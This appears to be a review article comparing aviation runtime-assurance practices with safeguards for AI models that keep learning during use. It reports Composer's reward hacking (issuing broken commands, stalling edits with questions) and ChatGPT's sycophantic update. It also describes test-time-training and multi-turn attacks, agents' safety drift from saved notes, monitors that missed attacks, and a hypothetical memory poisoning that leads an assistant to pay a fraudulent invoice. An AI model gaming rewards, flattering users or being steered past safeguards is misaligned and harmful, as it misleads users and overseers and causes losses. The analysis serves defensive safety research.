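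Forgetting gives a cruder bound that does not require varied inputs. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) uses such a bound for a type of memory in which each step keeps at most a fraction ρ of the old value and adds at most V. The value can then never exceed V/(1 − ρ). This limit is 100 times V if ρ is 0.99 and 1,000 times V if ρ is 0.999, so a longer memory has a looser guarantee.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, studied a harder case, an image-recognition model whose memories also set their own learning rate and rate of forgetting. Without limits, an update could enlarge the memory, and the enlarged memory could then cause a larger update. They cap the step size at roughly

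(1 − fraction retained) / (distance between key and value)

If the distance is 0.5, the cap is 0.2 when the memory retains 90% at each step, and 0.02 when it retains 99%. With this cap and a second limit, the memory's size provably never grows while the model scans an image. Training broke down numerically without the cap, but removing the second limit made no difference to accuracy. A memory that can never grow is acceptable for one image, because it resets afterwards, but it would seriously restrict a model that had to keep learning for months.

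Other researchers have applied Lyapunov functions directly. *Recursive Dynamics in Fast-Weights Homeostatic Reentry Networks* (2025) sketches a proof that a network with leaky fast weights keeps its overall activity near a set level. *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift* (2025) uses a Lyapunov function to design updates that shrink a model's prediction error as its data change, and reports no earlier work of this kind on models that combine several types of data. Control engineers have had such proofs for decades, but theirs bound more useful quantities. In *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026), for instance, a neural controller changes during operation, and the proof bounds the state of the plant and the commands it receives.

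### Why bounded weights do not bound harm

For an aircraft, a bound on the state can guarantee safety. If engineers know that the structure survives 5 g and can prove that the acceleration stays below 4 g, they know the acceleration won't break it. The size of a memory isn't connected to harm in this way. A one-weight memory that returns 1 for "allow this request" and −1 for "refuse it" has the same size in both cases, so a limit on size that permits one also permits the other.

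The distance that weights move is no better. Luo and colleagues measured it in their smallest model, relative to the starting weights:

| What the model learned from | Movement of the weights | Prediction of human text |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text, in a loop | 0.0086 | Much worse |
| Text from a frozen copy | 0.0139 | Slightly worse |
| Human text | 0.0176 | Better |

The most harmful run moved the weights least. A limit of 0.01 on weight movement would have stopped the useful run but let the harmful one finish.

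A bound on average loss fails for a different reason: a harmful change may affect very few tokens. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time, and learning reduces this to 50%. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, the loss on a 1,000-token refusal changes only at that token, where it rises from 0.001 to 0.693. The average loss therefore rises by 0.0007. Tandon and colleagues treat a difference of 0.001 as too small to be statistically significant, so by that standard a change that made the model comply half the time would not be significant either.

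A proof about harm would need a measure of harm that a computer could calculate for each output, as it can calculate the load on a wing. Developers train classifiers to score text for danger, but these classifiers are also neural networks and can be wrong. Whether a passage is dangerous also often depends on who reads it and what they do next.

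## Which assurance practices carry over to AI models that keep learning?

Approving an update procedure and its tests is the practice for controlling in-flight learning that carries over best to AI models, provided the updates are hours or days apart. Resets carry over too, if they clear everything the system has learned. Limits, monitors and frozen backups carry over only in part, because they rely on a measurable boundary between safe and dangerous. Engineers have such a boundary for the load on a wing but not for a conversation.

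The experimental results below are published. The comparisons with aircraft and the judgements about which practices carry over are inferences unless a source is cited.

### Limiting how far learning can go

A limit keeps an aircraft safe if engineers can work out the worst effect of anything the limit permits. NASA could do this for the F-15 because the limiter restricted the network's commands and a loads model calculated the stress those commands would put on the fuselage.

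Nobody can do the same calculation for a language model's weights. Developers can restrict the amount of learning, for instance by allowing only a few training steps, but that limit is a poor guide to behaviour. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) let models train briefly on each request before answering it, then restored the original weights. They took ten answers to each of 50 harmful requests. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 4% to 17% on average. In one model, Qwen3-8B, a single training step raised the share from 0 to 16%, but ten steps raised it only to 2%. Those increases are only eight requests and one request, but they don't support the idea that less learning is safer.

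Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, hardly changed in this test. They were much less robust when the person making the request could also supply training examples, which raised the average across all models to 95%.

Another option is to limit the loss of safety itself. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) defines a tolerance for how far a model's safety may drift during training. Measuring the drift takes a lot of computation because the model must be tested under many small changes to its weights, so the method instead filters out the training samples likely to cause the most drift. This may well reduce drift, but it doesn't check whether the model stays within the tolerance.

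The closest match to the F-15's limiter is a limit on an AI agent's actions. If an agent has no access to a bank account, it can't spend the money, whatever its weights are. This works for any harm that can be described in terms of permissions, but not for harms such as bad advice to a user.

### Keeping a frozen version to fall back on

Brat and Pai recommend verifying that an aircraft's backup is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might switch to it. A frozen language model doesn't meet that condition as a backup, because its developers have tested it but can't show that it responds safely to every input.

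*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference freezing makes. It compared four chat models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, each updating a small set of added weights after every user message, with frozen copies that received the same messages. Each of the 100 test sessions led up to a harmful request over twelve messages. The table shows how often the models complied.

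| Model | One answer: frozen → learning | At least one of ten answers: frozen → learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 72% | 67% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% → 63% | 69% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% → 31% | 20% → 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% → 23% | 19% → 43% |

Learning made every model less safe. Switching to a frozen copy would restore a known level of safety, but that level may not be good. The frozen copy of Qwen3-8B complied with 59 of the 100 requests.

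A frozen copy of the model may be more useful for comparison. *SEABench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that update themselves, pairs each agent with one that doesn't update, so a difference in their behaviour suggests that the updates caused it. Developers could run the same comparison after deployment.

Freezing the weights is also not enough if the system keeps notes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents that saved notes from harmless tasks and consulted them later, with no change to their weights. Unsafe behaviour increased in all seven models on all three safety tests. On one test of harmful web tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

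In a version where the notes kept growing during use, GPT-4o reached 51%, but only 38% when the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, so longer prompts were not the cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the harm to the content of the notes, which described how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused more harmless requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also found that safety declined as agents accumulated memory. A fallback therefore has to restore the notes as well as the weights.

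Fallback speed also differs. When a monitor disconnected the F-15's network, the aircraft returned to conventional control within about a second. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a much slower fallback after an ordinary retraining update made ChatGPT flatter users and reinforce their negative emotions. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The fallback worked, but it couldn't undo the conversations people had already had.

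### Resetting what the model has learned

The Moon rocket's adaptive gain can safely return to 1 because the conventional controller can fly the rocket at that value. Resetting a model is easier in one way, since a computer can restore an exact copy of earlier weights without having to keep a vehicle flying in the meantime.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, compared resets in image classifiers that adapt to gradually changing image damage, such as noise. The classifiers learn from their own predictions, so errors accumulate until they assign almost every image to a few classes. These are the accuracies for one adaptation method:

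| | Easiest images | Hardest images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 1.3% |
| Adaptation without resets | 43.2% | 0.3% |
| Full reset at fixed intervals | 49.5% | 9.8% |
| Partial reset when predictions become too concentrated | 51.2% | 17.1% |

On the hardest images, adaptation without resets was worse than no adaptation. The partial reset starts with the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to begin, so it keeps more of what the model has learned. The method also includes steps to recover useful knowledge, so the timing of the resets doesn't explain the whole improvement. Unnecessary resets did little harm. Lim and colleagues found that a more sensitive trigger improved accuracy even when it caused more false alarms.

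However, the trigger may not suit a language model. Concentrated predictions are a good sign of collapse in a classifier, but a chatbot that has become more willing to help with dangerous requests can still write varied, fluent text.

It also matters what the reset clears. In a further test on Qwen3-8B, Feng and colleagues removed the learned weights, the earlier conversation or both before making the harmful request:

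| What remained | Complied in one answer | Complied in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and learned weights | 73% | 85% |
| Conversation only | 60% | 80% |
| Learned weights only | 8% | 35% |
| Neither | 1% | 5% |

Resetting the weights alone did little to lower the compliance rate, because the conversation still pushed the model towards compliance. Deleting the conversation alone lowered the rate much more but left an effect in the weights that a user who opened a new chat would not see. Only clearing both brought the rate close to zero.

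Even a complete reset of the weights can come too late to prevent harm. Antonelli and colleagues restored the weights after every answer, but the harm occurred within a single answer, before the reset.

### Monitoring in operation

The F-15's monitors measured quantities such as acceleration and estimated load 80 times a second, and engineers knew which values were dangerous. An AI monitor also needs a quantity whose dangerous values are known, and it must be able to measure that quantity soon enough to act on it.

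For image classifiers, a monitor can track the error rate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built an alarm for models that adapt without being given the correct answers. It estimates errors from the model's uncertainty, after calibration on 1,000 labelled images. They set it to go off when the average error rate was more than 5 percentage points above its original level, with at most a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm. It detected severe image noise within 25 steps and stayed silent on normal images. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving every image the same label.

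The false-alarm guarantee depends on an assumption about how well the model's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, and checking that assumption requires the correct answers. For methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty separated them poorly, and the alarm failed until the researchers chose a different measure.

The alarm can also be slow, because it tracks the average since monitoring began. If a model performs normally for 1,000 steps and its error rate then jumps by 20 points, the average takes another 333 steps to rise by 5 points. Allowing for statistical uncertainty adds further delay.

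Harmful behaviour in a language model is harder to measure. Antonelli and colleagues proposed a detector that checks whether learning has made a fixed set of harmful texts more likely, and it caught their own basic attacks. But when Feng and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, it flagged none of their 100 attack sessions, 73 of which had succeeded. When they applied it to each update separately, it flagged 80% of the attack sessions but also 81% of the harmless ones. Learning had mainly changed how the model responded to one request, so a general set of harmful texts became barely more likely.

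Screening the user's messages worked much better. A separate safety model flagged all 100 attack sequences before the final request, on average at about the seventh message. Its usefulness in practice would also depend on how often it interrupted ordinary conversations. It would probably not have prevented the decline Zhao and colleagues found, because their agents learned only from harmless tasks.

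### Stopping when the data are uninformative

Engineers could set the F-15's dead zones, which ignored small errors, from the errors they saw in simulated flights of an undamaged aircraft.

The learning method that Feng and colleagues tested has a similar rule, which skips messages that the model already predicts well because there is little to learn from them. With the stricter of two settings, the model learned from a message only if it gave the message's tokens a typical probability below about 5%. This changed the rate of harmful compliance by no more than 4 percentage points, because at most 2% of the attack messages were predictable enough to skip.

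The threshold tests whether a message is surprising, not whether it is trustworthy. Aircraft designers rarely need to make that distinction, because turbulence isn't an attempt to mislead the controller. The same threshold might work better against the feedback loop described earlier, because the repetitive text that drives the loop is easy to predict.

Controlling the source of the text a model learns from looks more promising. When Feng and colleagues kept the hostile conversation but had the model learn from unrelated or harmless text instead, most of the added harm disappeared. A developer could therefore let an assistant read any document but learn only from approved ones. However, the assistant would then adapt less to its user, and that adaptation is the reason for having it learn.

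### Approving the update procedure

Under a change control plan, a regulator approves the update procedure once. Such a plan is impractical for a controller that changes many times a second but feasible for a model that changes a few times a day.

The coding company Cursor already retrains its Composer model on users' reactions in cycles of about five hours, which would allow roughly 1,750 versions a year. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from real use, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and runs a set of tests. It releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline.

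In a comparison between groups of users, the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor had earlier used an even shorter cycle for its code-completion model, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next. The new completion model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures show that frequent updates can be practical, but they don't measure safety.

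Composer's problems came from its training procedure. The developers had excluded invalid commands from the training data, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The developers found this second fault through monitoring and changed the reward. A regulator who approved such a procedure would have to examine the reward as closely as the tests.

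Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to test for. Before OpenAI released its flattering update, its standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and went ahead. OpenAI has since said it will add one and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. Tests of aviation software have the same weakness when the software's requirements are incomplete.

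Frequent updates add a risk of gradual decline. If each version is allowed to score 0.1 points lower than the one before, 100 versions could lose 10 points without any of them failing. With a new version every five hours, as for Composer, that would take about three weeks. Comparing every version with a fixed original would prevent this. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends recording each change so that developers can see whether small steps add up to drift. It also says that safety should be checked both when the system accepts an update and when it uses the result. In Zhao's experiment, for example, the notes were harmless when the agents saved them but became harmful in a different task.

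### A worked case: an assistant that remembers through its weights

Suppose a company offers an assistant that reads a user's email, answers questions and pays invoices. After each session, the assistant updates a small set of memory weights and keeps them for the next session. The table applies the practices above to this system, whose safeguards are also hypothetical.

| Safeguard | What it could be | Where it is weaker than in an aircraft |
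|---|---|---|
| Envelope | A list of permitted actions, a spending cap, and a fixed range for the memory weights | Permissions cannot exclude harmful advice, and nobody has verified the range of weights |
| Monitor | A separate model that screens text before the assistant learns from it and checks actions before they happen, plus a fixed set of test questions after each session | The screening model can be wrong, and harm may appear days later, outside the conversation |
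| Fallback | The original weights with an empty memory, and no permission to act | Developers have tested this version but not verified it |
| Reset | The last memory that passed the tests, with later notes and conversations deleted | It cannot reverse a payment, and the saved memory may already contain the fault |

Now suppose a fraudster sends emails that describe one supplier's invoices as routine and already agreed. The screening model classifies the emails as ordinary business correspondence and lets the assistant learn from them. The test questions don't mention this supplier, so the new memory passes the test. Ten days later a false invoice arrives, and the assistant pays it without asking the user.

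Of the four safeguards, only the spending cap limits the loss. The monitor treats the payment as a permitted action. Once the user notices, the company can restore an older memory, but the money may be gone by then. The company also has to find out first which session introduced the fault, which is a good reason to keep a record of every update, as Brat and Pai recommend for data from aircraft monitors.

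In an aircraft, the monitor switches to the backup controller while the backup can still recover the aircraft. An irreversible payment can't be recovered once it is made, so the check has to happen before the payment. The company could hold each payment to a new account for a day and ask the user to confirm it. This would slow the service, but it would create something like a recoverable region, because the payment could still be cancelled during the delay.

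A low miss rate also gives less protection against hostile users and senders than against wind gusts, because attackers can reword a failed attempt and try again. If the screening model misses 1% of attacks and the misses are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. If one session in 10,000 is hostile and the screen wrongly flags 1% of the others, only about one alarm in 100 will be real.

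The tests after each session can't fill the gap. Even if the model answered 3,000 test requests without a failure, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 requests of the kind tested, which doesn't include the fraudster's invoice.

Unlike an aircraft in flight, the assistant can usually stop and wait for a person, as the taxiing aircraft in the Collins demonstration could. A fallback that only reads and answers questions is therefore safer than the same frozen model with permission to make payments, mostly because it lacks that permission. Stopping can still cause harm, since an agent that halts halfway through moving files may leave some of them missing.

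### Does aviation's approach transfer?

Supporters of runtime assurance for AI point to the limits of testing. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that evaluation before release can't provide enough assurance because nobody can list all the ways a language-model agent might fail. It cites a benchmark on which none of sixteen popular agents scored above 60% for safety. These scores are good evidence that agents need safeguards, but they don't show that layers of monitors would work.

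*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the Simplex architecture for machines that contain large AI models, with switching thresholds that engineers calibrate from tests. Transfer is easiest for these machines, because a robot or vehicle has a physical state to measure and may have a simple safe controller. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that control engineers have traditionally defined safety as staying within a known set of safe states. It says that learned components challenge this approach, and that systems also need to respond to events outside any set their designers specified.

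*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers Simplex relevant to AI agents but calls applying it "non-trivial", because these agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. One reply is that Simplex depends on limiting what the untrusted part can do before a capable backup takes over, whatever the reason for the failure. This reply is sound for an agent that moves files or money through a narrow set of commands, but it doesn't help when the dangerous output is a paragraph of text, because the monitor then has to judge meaning.

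Some papers that borrow from runtime assurance acknowledge this point. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that AI agents propose to cloud systems. The gate strictly enforces the approval process, but the judgement of whether a change is sensible is probabilistic. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model proposes an industrial action and an independent evaluator decides whether it is admissible. The paper states that this arrangement does not inherit the formal guarantees of runtime assurance. Both sides can therefore accept the architecture and still disagree about how much assurance it provides.

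One response is to quantify the uncertainty, as the three-layer proposal does with probabilistic contracts. Each layer guarantees something with a stated probability as long as its assumptions hold. If each of three layers breaks its guarantee in at most one action in 1,000, at least one guarantee will be broken in at most three actions in 1,000. For an agent that takes 200 actions a day, that is an average of up to 0.6 failures a day, which may be acceptable for drafting emails but not for paying invoices. The calculation is valid only while the assumptions hold, and an attacker will look for inputs that break them.

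A safety case, of the kind Rushby proposed for adaptive systems, makes those assumptions explicit. Brat and Pai suggest that, where possible, the monitor should check the safety argument itself during operation. For the assistant, the argument might depend on the assumptions that the memory has learned only from screened text and that the user confirmed every payment to a new account. Software can check both after any number of updates. The argument also depends on the screening model recognising hostile text. Software can't check that, so the case would need separate evidence for it, and new evidence whenever attackers changed their methods.
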